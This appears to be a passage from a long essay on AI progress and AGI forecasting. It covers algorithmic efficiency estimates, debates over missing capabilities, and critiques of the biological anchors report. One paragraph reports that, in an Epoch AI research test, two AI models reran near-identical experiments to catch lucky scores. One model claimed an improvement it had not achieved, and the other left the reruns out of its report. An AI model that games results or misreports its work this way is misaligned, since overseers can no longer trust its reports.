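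Ho and colleagues updated their estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Most AI tests become too easy within a few years, so no single test can measure progress for long. Ho and colleagues therefore put models and tests on one scale, where a model that does well on a hard test is placed high even if it never took the older tests. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) that positions on this scale rise with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute brings roughly the same improvement.

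Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The MIT reconstruction for 2012 to 2023 gives a decline of only 2.1-fold a year. Over three years, these rates would reduce the compute needed by about 216-fold and 9-fold. The estimates differ partly because Epoch's uses test results from finished models, so it includes the effects of better data and later training. Both rates are totals, so they cannot show how many ideas were involved.

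MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher estimate. It compares the most efficient models that reached each level of capability between 2023 and 2025, and finds that efficiency rose 16- to 60-fold per year. A commenter objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less compute and no unusual insight. The objection is a good one for anyone counting ideas, because ordinary methods look like progress when compared with inefficient ones.

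### Kaplan's statement

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, has made the strongest recent claim for the importance of algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's internal measurements in reply to similar figures from OpenAI, and wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in the world, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.

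This is hard to explain with the transformer's growing advantage alone. That advantage grows only when training runs get bigger, and Kaplan says a run's size has become a poor guide to what a model can do. Most of the recent gains must then have come from other sources, such as newer methods, better data or reinforcement learning.

His figures show how much the last of these can matter. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss after the first stage of training, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026, in Chinese) reports a larger gap at OpenAI, where GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 had nearly identical losses but scored 127 and 142.5. Experiments that measure only loss, like those at MIT, would not detect these differences.

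According to the same report, Anthropic runs thousands of environments for reinforcement learning, each of which gives a model tasks to practise and a way to score them. The general method can be explained in a sentence, but each environment is a separate piece of work, and a mistake in one can teach a model bad habits. So even if one insight is behind most of the recent progress, developers may need a lot of content, in Hanson's sense, to benefit from it.

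Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Besides the final training run, developers use it to test ideas, generate training text and run reinforcement learning. A company could therefore make rapid algorithmic progress with modest training runs and still depend on enormous data centres. If most experiments fail, the number of ideas that end up in a model is a poor measure of the compute used to find them.

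Kaplan's statement and the public measurements don't show how many ideas Anthropic has used. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the pace of the company's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, explained that publishing what drives the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. His worry suggests that at least some of the methods would be useful to other companies, but it doesn't show whether the speedup came from a few big ideas or many small ones.

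## Do today's AI systems still lack a basic idea?

Researchers who build AI largely agree that current systems learn little after training, need a lot of data, lose track of long histories and have a weak grasp of the physical world. In 2025 and 2026 the same researchers disagreed about how many new ideas it would take to fix these weaknesses, with answers ranging from none to several.

### Three positions

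Some expect present methods to be enough, given more compute, better data and a lot of engineering. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2018 talk that compute was growing too fast for anyone to rule out AGI in the near term. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). *AGI, ASI, A∗I* (2026) quotes his reasoning that anyone who eyeballs the rate of improvement will arrive at 2026 or 2027. The argument needs no theory of intelligence, but it assumes that the missing abilities will come the same way the existing ones did.

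A Google DeepMind team that includes Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg is more cautious. In *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), they write that the design of a human-level system is "more concrete than ever (but not certain)". They attribute past efficiency gains mostly to many small changes, whereas the MIT researchers credited the transformer with most of them.

In a January interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, Hassabis leaned towards thinking that AGI still needed one or two big breakthroughs. By April, in Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, he put the chance that any were missing at "about 50-50" and doubted that there were more than two. 鉅亨網's *Google DeepMind執行長：5到10年AGI將至、衝擊力將是工業革命10倍* reported in December 2025 that he also described progress towards AGI as half scaling and half innovation. That remark is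 about how to divide the work and doesn't give the odds that an idea is missing, since a company that was sure one was missing could still divide its work equally.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research. He added a few days later that scaling would keep bringing improvements but something important would still be missing.

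Others want a different approach. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in November 2025 to start the company AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he still described language models as a dead end in July 2026. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told Patel in September 2025 that language models learn what a person would say, rather than what will happen if they act. He wants systems that pursue goals and learn from the results throughout their lives. Steven Byrnes, who bases his argument on the cortex, also wants a different approach.

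The main disagreement between these groups is not about how many ideas are missing. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun expects "a few conceptual breakthroughs", close to Hassabis's one or two. But Hassabis is certain that large models like today's will be a key part of AGI, while LeCun would build the core of the system differently. Carmack and Byrnes hope that a handful of people could find the answer, but LeCun thinks the problem is so hard that it will take the whole scientific community.

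### Hassabis's changing dates

Hassabis has changed his forecast dates for AGI much more than his list of missing abilities. In September 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years, according to Windows Central's *Google DeepMind CEO dismisses claims of PhD-level AI as "nonsense"*, and he repeated this in January 2026. In February he said five to eight years (Observer, 2026). In a talk at Stanford in May he said 2030, plus or minus a year (McDowell, 2026). In October he said two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

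Between January and October, the middle of his range therefore moved more than four years earlier, from mid-2033 to spring 2029. But his forecasts have not always moved earlier. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes a previous interview in which he said AGI was probably three to five years away.

Tom's Guide links Hassabis's growing confidence to progress with agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Hassabis also admitted that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AI more seriously, so his public dates may not be pure estimates. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, the critic Gary Marcus sided with the January forecast over the May one, arguing that the gaps Hassabis had listed in January, such as the inability to invent a new theory of physics, were good reasons to expect no AGI this decade.

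### Learning after training

Most language models stop learning when their developers release them. Hassabis describes them as "kind of frozen", according to Observer. A model can use a correction during a conversation, but its parameters stay the same, so it starts the next conversation without that correction.

Developers could keep training the model on each new experience, but new learning tends to damage old learning, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a tiny network has three parameters, a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0. It answers an old question with a + b, which correctly gives 2. It answers a new question with b + c, which should give 3. Training on the new question alone raises b and c by the same amount, to 2 and 1. The new answer is then right, but the old answer becomes 3, which is wrong. The values 1, 1 and 2 would answer both questions correctly, and the network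 can reach such values if developers keep training it on the old question alongside the new one.

DeepMind used this kind of practice, called experience replay, in its Atari-playing program in 2013. Hassabis told Y Combinator that the idea came partly from the brain, which replays important episodes during sleep. So researchers already have one piece of a solution, but they have not shown how to make it work for a general model that learns from millions of users, some of whom will teach it false things.

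Today's systems rely on the context window, the text a model can consult while it works. Developers also release new models every few months, and these can learn from what went wrong with the old ones. Hassabis calls these arrangements "duct tape". Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads work on Google's Gemini models, said in May 2026 that seven years earlier he would have called today's models AGI, but that they still could not learn from experience, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*.

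Tests in 2026 gave mixed results. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test in which models play a complex board game repeatedly, and reported that they struggled to improve. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that a model can learn within a task while its parameters stay fixed. But short games cannot show whether a model would keep improving for months, as a new employee does.

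### Learning from few examples

Someone who reads and hears 30,000 words a day encounters about 220 million by the age of 20. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, tens of thousands of times as much. Sutskever thinks the underlying problem is that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who becomes excellent at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice, but will probably have a worse career than a gifted student who practised for 100.

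LeCun makes a related complaint in *Learning Abstractions*. Companies pay experts to write good answers and train models on them, but people can ask an endless number of questions. A model that seems brilliant on common questions may therefore fail on an unusual version of one.

Current systems make up for this by doing most of their learning in advance. After training on trillions of tokens, a model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its context window. If a prompt contains three invoices and the correct way to file each one, the model can usually file a fourth. Developers also generate more practice material by computer, especially in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

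Comparisons with people therefore depend on when one starts counting the learner's experience. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after years of seeing and moving, with a brain that evolution had already shaped. GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a trained model can now learn some new tasks about as efficiently as a person. It does not reduce the amount of data needed for the first stage of training. If the world has enough text and practice problems, AI developers may never need to match a child's efficiency. They would need to where data are scarce, as with rare diseases or experiments that take years.

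### Long-term memory

Memory is partly a separate problem from continual learning, since a system might remember last week's meeting without getting better at its job. People can hold only about seven digits in working memory, while some models have context windows of a million tokens or more. Hassabis thinks such large context windows are a brute-force solution because the model stores everything, including what is unimportant or wrong, and then has to find what matters.

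He told Y Combinator that a million tokens hold only about 20 minutes of live video. At that rate, an assistant that watched someone's life for 16 hours a day would use about 1.4 billion tokens in a month. With ordinary attention, processing 1,440 times as many tokens takes about two million times as many comparisons between them. Developers have found forms of attention that need less computation, but storing only the important parts of the month would still be better, if they could do it.

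Many agents now write notes to themselves or search a database of old conversations. They also use compaction, which replaces older material with a summary. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) shows how much this can matter with an example from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The official software threw away a model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its earliest actions. When two OpenAI researchers kept the reasoning and used compaction instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

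The model was the same in both cases, so the lower score partly reflected the software around it and was not proof of a missing idea. But a summary can leave out a detail that matters later, and people seem to handle this better than today's agents. Of the candidates for a missing idea, memory looks the most likely to be solved by many practical improvements rather than a single discovery.

### Models of the physical world

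LeCun's main candidate is a world model, which takes the present state of the world and a possible action and predicts the next state. A robot with a good world model could predict that pushing a glass towards the edge of a table would make it fall, and choose a different action. LeCun argues that this is how people plan in unfamiliar situations.

He thinks language models are a poor route to such predictions because text is unusually easy to predict. A model can give a probability to every possible next word, but nobody can list all possible next frames of a video. Suppose a car is equally likely to turn left or right, and a pixel will be 1 if it turns left and 0 if it turns right. If training penalises the square of the error, a guess of 1 has an average penalty of 0.5, while a guess of one half has a penalty of 0.25. The network therefore learns to predict the average of the two outcomes,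 an image with a faint car on each road.

LeCun's alternative, called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), uses two networks. The first, the encoder, turns each frame into a shorter description, and the second predicts the next frame's description rather than its pixels. The encoder can keep the car's position and leave out the movement of every leaf beside the road. Training has to prevent the encoder from giving every frame the same description, because the second network could then predict perfectly without learning anything about the video.

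Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reports on an October 2026 study by LeCun and Randall Balestriero in which a small model with suitable training data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. This supports the view that text is an inefficient way to learn about physical things. But a better picture of the world is only one part of general intelligence, and no system of this kind can yet do the range of work that language models do. According to The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion to develop the approach, but LeCun gave no date for its first world model.

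Hassabis also considers world models essential for robots, because people rarely write down how objects move and touch. He would build them on top of models like Gemini, which already learn from images, sound and video as well as text. He told his Stanford audience that his one scientific surprise in 15 years was how well transformers could learn language from the internet without acting in the world. He suspects that the people who rate a model's answers pass on some of their own experience of the world. If he is right, world models may add to today's systems rather than replace them.

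LeCun's criticism of language models also depends on a narrow definition. He says that a pure language model does not search for a solution, but he accepts that some systems, which he calls "no longer pure LLMs", generate many candidate answers and use another network to choose the best. Most leading systems now do some reasoning of this kind, so the simplest form of his argument does not apply to them.

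### Evidence that present methods are enough

In August 2026 an unreleased version of OpenAI's Astra solved ten open problems in mathematics for a total of about $2,000. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company had also tried and failed to solve other major problems, and had solved none of the Millennium Prize problems, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Three months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Volunteers certified it within a day, according to *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (Linford, 2026).

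The proof shows that systems built on language models can help solve the deepest problems in mathematics. It is weaker evidence that no basic idea is missing, because mathematics, like Go, lets a model practise endlessly while a computer checks the results. The question also came from Bernhard Riemann, who posed it in 1859, and Hassabis thinks that coming up with a great conjecture is much harder than proving one. LeCun, unimpressed for another reason, joked that an AI that still can't drive is a strange kind of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*). Driverless taxis exist, but their makers built them specially for driving, so his complaint still applies to general systems.

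Some critics say such models only recombine what they have read. GPT-5.6 Sol disproved a 30-year-old statistics conjecture in about 90 minutes by combining known methods in an unusual way, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture in 90 minutes*. But the previous model had failed on the same problem after about 20 hours of work with several agents. Human discoveries often combine known methods too, and nobody has drawn a clear line between a very good combination and a new idea.

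The Remote Labor Index is better evidence about breadth. It measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects, in fields such as design, architecture and video, at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Many of these projects have no answer that a program can check, so the rise cannot come only from practice on mathematics and code.

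An increase of that size in 13 months, with no publicly known change as basic as the transformer, is the strongest evidence for the first position. But the best agent still fails on most of the projects, and Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were only about 21%. A freelance project also comes with instructions and ends when the client has the result, so an agent could do well on every project in the index and still be unable to learn a job over a year.

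### Evidence that something is missing

If AI systems had everything that human researchers have, they should be able to invent better ways of training AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by Epoch AI. The test used a recent human invention that the models could not have read about, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In SDPO, a model attempts a task and receives feedback. The same model then acts as a teacher, using the feedback to judge what it should have written, and training moves the answers it gives without feedback closer to the teacher's.

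Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to each invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours on graphics chips and no internet access. The models had to come up with the ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. For example, if the old method had scored 50 and SDPO 60, Sol's would have scored 51.5. The 15% figure corrects for how much Sol's method slowed training, and without that correction it would be 35%. Even this small gain seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model reported one.

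Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its report entirely. This is a problem for research as well as for honesty, because a researcher who mistakes luck for progress will keep building on ideas that don't work.

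Epoch then tested newer models, whose training data probably covered SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but still did not match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and stopped after several bad results. So part of the problem was carrying out the right idea, even when it was already available. The test is therefore weaker evidence that AI lacks some special source of creativity, because a person with good ideas but poor judgement about experiments would have the same trouble.

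The standard was also high, because SDPO is a published success and most ideas that human researchers try do not work. An average researcher with the same budget might have failed as well. One invention is also a small sample. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in another contest, to train a small image-recognition network as fast as possible, Fable introduced new changes, whereas earlier models had mostly shortened the training schedule. For comparison, *An apple picking model for AI R&D* notes that the human-made optimiser Muon cut the training time in the NanoGPT speedrun by 21% on its own.

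AI agents are quickly getting better at ordinary research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on tasks that take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October 2026. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found that agents lacked creativity and judgement, but left open whether more targeted training could supply them. If it can, Epoch's result reflects a lack of practice. The case for a missing idea would be much stronger if the scores stayed low after developers trained models on hundreds of research projects.

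### What would count as a test?

Success at a task shows that a system has an ability, but not whether developers needed a new idea to produce it. Reasoning is the clearest example. Around 2023, many people said that language models could not reason and needed something more. Later models reason well, so supporters of scaling can say that nothing was missing. But *AGI, ASI, A∗I* argues that reasoning models were themselves a major advance, and asks where AI would be if everyone had decided three years earlier that it needed nothing else.

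This reply is right, at least on the definition of an insight used here, because training for reasoning is easy to describe and helps with many tasks. It also built on language models rather than replacing them. That history fits Hassabis's position better than LeCun's, and it counts against anyone who thought in 2023 that larger models alone would be enough. If a company solved continual learning next year by combining replay, notes and frequent retraining, the two sides would likewise disagree about whether that was a breakthrough or engineering.

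Because AI companies keep some of their methods secret, outsiders also cannot tell whether the rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index required a new idea. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that "it's hard to know what we need".

The Free Press Journal reports that Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test," in which researchers would train a system only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Passing would be impressive, but failing would prove little, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. Hassabis has also asked whether a system could invent a game as good as Go from a short description of what such a game should be like. He allows that today's systems might already be able to invent Go if a sufficiently creative person used them.

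A more useful test would fix the training method in advance and vary only the amount of compute and data. Researchers could give each model an unfamiliar job and compare its performance on the hundredth day with its performance on the first. If larger models improved steadily on the job, continual learning would not need a new idea. If models still didn't improve on the job after several tenfold increases in compute, LeCun and Sutton would have much better evidence for their view than they have now.

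## Which steps do forecasts leave unexplained?

Many forecasts of AGI combine careful measurements with a step that nobody can explain. For example, a forecaster may know how fast computer chips are improving but not why any number of them would produce general intelligence. Yudkowsky's *Say Not “Complexity”* describes a simple way to keep such gaps visible.

Yudkowsky asked Marcello, who later worked with him on AI theory, how an AI might teach itself to solve a Rubik's Cube. It would have to discover macros, which are sequences of turns that move a few pieces and leave the rest where they were. Marcello began to answer that the AI would need "complexity" to do various things. Yudkowsky stopped him because complexity doesn't make any particular outcome more likely, and a very complex program might never discover a macro.

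The two of them later agreed to say "magic" whenever they reached something they did not understand, as in "X magically does Y". The word reminded them that the problem was still unsolved, whereas "complexity" or "emergence" could make them feel they had solved it. Yudkowsky suspects that researchers often hide such gaps because journals prefer papers that look complete. The founders of an AI company have an even stronger motive to hide them, since otherwise they would have to admit that they don't yet know how to build their product.

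A step in a forecast is unexplained if the forecaster predicts that a capability will appear but gives neither a mechanism nor a tested regularity. A regularity can be enough. Sailors, for example, used tide tables for centuries before Newton explained the tides.

### Hitting the problem with a big rock

In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) listed five popular proposals for building AI without understanding intelligence:

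- Run the best neural networks on a computer as fast as the brain.
- Wait until the internet is complex enough to become intelligent.
- Give a computer an enormous number of common-sense facts.
- Scan the brain and copy it part by part.
- Repeat evolution on a gigantic computer.

He thought people who make such proposals replace understanding with a large quantity of something, and compared this to hitting the problem with "a really big rock". One acquaintance insisted that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars and arrive as soon as anyone was willing to spend that much, but the figure gave no indication of what to spend the money on.

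Yudkowsky conceded that people who believe in such a method may be right. He expected copying the brain or repeating evolution to work eventually, although evolution might require a computer the size of the Moon. Both methods repeat something that has already produced intelligence, so the main uncertainty is how many resources they would take. An unexplained step therefore limits how confident anyone should be in a forecast's date, but it doesn't show that the forecast is false.

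### Four forecasts with the gap marked

In each of the following arguments, the word "magically" marks the unexplained step. Some forecasters start with compute:

1. The compute that AI companies can afford is growing at a steady rate.
2. By a certain year, a company will be able to train a system with some very large amount of it.
3. A system trained with that much compute magically has general intelligence.

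The growth is well documented. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. More compute lowers a language model's loss along a smooth curve. But nobody has measured how low the loss must be before a model can do any job, so the forecaster has to choose the "very large amount" in some other way.

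Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* calculates an upper limit on this amount, assuming that models like today's remain dominant. Because an upper limit is probably too high, Epoch then reduces it by a fixed rule. The rule moves each estimate to five-sevenths of its distance from 10<sup>25</sup> on a logarithmic scale, so 10<sup>32</sup> operations becomes 10<sup>30</sup>. That hundredfold reduction is a judgement, because nobody has yet built a system that would show how many operations are needed.

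Other forecasts extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI can finish. METR times people on a set of tasks, then estimates how long a task can be before a model fails at it half the time. The argument usually runs:

1. This length doubles every few months.
2. In a few years, AI will finish tasks that take a person months.
3. Most human work consists of tasks no longer than that.
4. A system that can finish the test tasks can magically do all the other work of the same length.

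Suppose the length is now six hours and doubles every five months. It would reach a working month (167 hours) in two years and a working year (2,000 hours) in three and a half. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach them in almost three years and almost five. So for tasks like those in the tests, the date doesn't depend much on the exact rate.

It is harder to explain why the trend should continue. If a model finishes half of all one-day tasks, and a month-long project is 20 such tasks in a row, its chance of finishing the project is less than one in a million. To succeed at month-long projects, models must become much better at avoiding or correcting mistakes. They improved in this way as they went from tasks of minutes to tasks of hours, which is a good reason to expect a few more doublings.

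There is much less evidence for the last step. METR's tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and a definite result. Many year-long jobs involve learning from colleagues and customers, which today's systems do badly. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander replies that AI may never need a horizon of years. He doubts that the average employee stays at an AI company for more than a year, and he argues that a chain of people with shorter horizons can therefore do valuable work. But new employees learn the job from colleagues before those colleagues leave, and a chain of AI agents would need some equivalent.

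Alexander also reports the AI Futures team's guess that AI could begin seriously improving itself once its time horizon reaches a few weeks to a few months. He warns that the corresponding number on METR's graph might be completely different. Without a way to convert between the two, a forecaster can read a date off the graph but can't tell what AI will be able to do by then.

A forecaster who thinks something is missing may expect AI to supply it:

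1. Today's AI lacks some ability that AGI needs.
2. AI does a growing share of the work in AI research.
3. Research therefore speeds up.
4. AI magically finds what was missing.

The researcher Tom Davidson published a detailed model of this kind in 2023. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes the model, in which capability rises continuously with training compute and with work on better algorithms. It defines AGI as AI that can readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. *Takeoff speeds update* reran the model with newer data from Epoch AI, in which effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) was growing about 12-fold a year. The original version had assumed about 2.5-fold.

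The model therefore gives an earlier date, but it still assumes that enough research will produce whatever is missing. Whether it will depends on which ability is missing. An AI with a poor memory could still run thousands of experiments on memory, but an AI that can't tell a good idea from a lucky result would need better judgement to discover how to improve its judgement. This may be a real obstacle, because both AI models in Epoch's research test treated lucky results as progress. People can supply the judgement in the meantime, but then they still limit the speed of the research.

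Sceptics about AGI often leave a gap too:

1. Current methods lack an essential ability.
2. Supplying it will take a new idea.
3. That idea is magically decades away.

The first two claims may be well supported, as LeCun's arguments about the physical world partly are. But someone who accepts both still needs a reason to think the idea will take decades, because failing to see a solution is not evidence that it is far off. Gary Marcus's case against AGI this decade is a milder version of this argument. Yudkowsky notes in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that two years before the first aeroplane and the first nuclear weapon, people were saying each was 50 years away. Others had predicted decades too early that they would come soon.

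### The biological anchors report

The most detailed forecast based on compute is a 2020 report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. It predicts the arrival of "transformative AI", which Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* describes as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

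Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. She then estimated how quickly better algorithms would reduce this amount, how quickly compute would get cheaper and how much companies would be willing to spend. In her forecast, transformative AI becomes possible when a company can afford enough compute to train it.

Nobody knew how much compute it needs, so Cotra used quantities from biology as stand-ins, or anchors. Epoch AI lists six:

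- The evolution anchor is all the compute that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons.
- The lifetime anchor is the compute that a human brain performs from birth to the age of 32.
- The genome anchor assumes a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.
- Three neural network anchors assume a network with about the processing power of a brain, and differ in how much data it needs for training.

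The anchors are extremely far apart. A brain that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would perform about 10<sup>24</sup> in 32 years (about a billion seconds), which is only about ten times the compute used to train GPT-3. The evolution anchor is many orders of magnitude higher. Alexander notes that it counts only nematodes, tiny worms so numerous that all other animals would add a negligible amount to the total.

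The three neural network anchors differ in their "effective horizon length", which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has helped. This can be clear almost immediately when the network predicts the next word, but may take a year when it runs a company. A year is about 30 million seconds, so testing one change could require 30 million times as much experience as it would on a task where the result is clear within a second.

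Cotra combined the biological anchors in a weighted average. The forecast assumes, without explanation, that training a transformative AI takes about as much compute as some biological process. Karnofsky thinks that objecting to this assumption misses the purpose of the report. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defends the method as a way to set limits on the date of transformative AI.

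This is a good defence of the evolution anchor. Evolution did produce intelligence, so companies that could afford to repeat its computation would have at least one way to build AI, even if they did not understand intelligence. It is a weaker defence of the 2052 median, because the median depends on how much weight each anchor gets.

### Yudkowsky's critique

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is an imaginary dialogue that begins in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second and projected that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010, so he expected human-level AI by then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

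According to Yudkowsky, the date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much compute AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of available compute but nothing comparable for the other two factors. Cotra's calculations were more careful, but Yudkowsky thought she had the same problem.

Yudkowsky compares forecasting AGI from the brain's compute to forecasting it from the brain's energy use. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argues that they also use compute differently, and that the compute comparison looks more reasonable only because people know less about it. This is a strong argument against treating any one anchor as the likely answer. But compute is more relevant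 than wattage, since more compute has made AI systems measurably more capable.

Cotra did try to allow for growing knowledge by assuming that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky called this a tunable parameter and suspected that it had helped produce a familiar answer. He cited a rule attributed to Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI about 30 years away. Vernor Vinge had said "within thirty years" in 1993, and Cotra's median forecast in 2020 was around 2050.

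Yudkowsky also doubted that a steady rate could describe AI progress. By his calculation, Cotra's rate implied that algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. If so, the methods of 2006 should have been able to match the AI of 2021 with 50 times as much compute. But researchers in 2006 did not know how to use that much compute well. The winning entry for a 2007 film recommendation prize averaged 107 separate models, because nobody knew how to get the same benefit from one larger model. An idea that makes extra compute useful can be worth far more than a steady annual improvement.

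Yudkowsky expected another shift of this kind if AGI took until 2050, and concluded that Cotra's dates were too late. In the dialogue, an imaginary Open Philanthropy objects that he can't know the anchors overestimate the compute AGI needs if they provide no information about it. He admits that there is "some justice to that" and separates the two claims. He says that the anchors are uninformative, and that his own model gives earlier dates for other reasons.

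In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answered that most of the critique concerned assumptions that Cotra's report explicitly does not make, including assumptions about how developers would build transformative AI. Cotra did not need to believe that developers would train a brain-sized network exactly as her calculation described, but her median date still depended on their method costing about as much as she estimated.

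### Which parameter was wrong?

According to Alexander's 2026 retrospective, Cotra's report was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly compute would get cheaper, but badly wrong about algorithms. She assumed that their efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, when the measured figure was about 200%.

Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research" on this part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of six image-recognition models. By 2019, the best of them needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to match its 2012 performance, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can work directly on a benchmark, but nobody could yet test improvements on a transformative system. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language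 and movement.

The annual rates look fairly similar, but they quickly produce very different totals:

| Source of the estimate | Gain in one year | Gain in six years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3-fold | 5-fold |
| Image-recognition study | 1.7-fold | 23-fold |
| Figure in the retrospective | 3-fold | 729-fold |

Even if Cotra had used the study's rate without slowing it, her model would have underestimated the six-year gain by a factor of about 32. Alexander explains that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for AlexNet's task, while the most advanced AI systems still had plenty of room to improve.

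The threefold rate is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that the compute needed halves every six to eight months, which is close to a threefold gain each year. But Gundlach and colleagues give a lower figure, and Epoch later gave a higher one. If some of the gain depends on scale, as the MIT experiments suggest, Cotra's separate terms for algorithms and compute are not independent.

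The strange anchors mattered much less than the error about algorithms. Alexander says that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Using only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, would give nearly the same dates. The blogger nostalgebraist had warned that such a complicated model could depend on one or two parameters, but had mentioned the algorithm forecast only briefly. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had objected that Cotra used single values for important quantities instead of ranges. Ranges might have given more weight to early dates.

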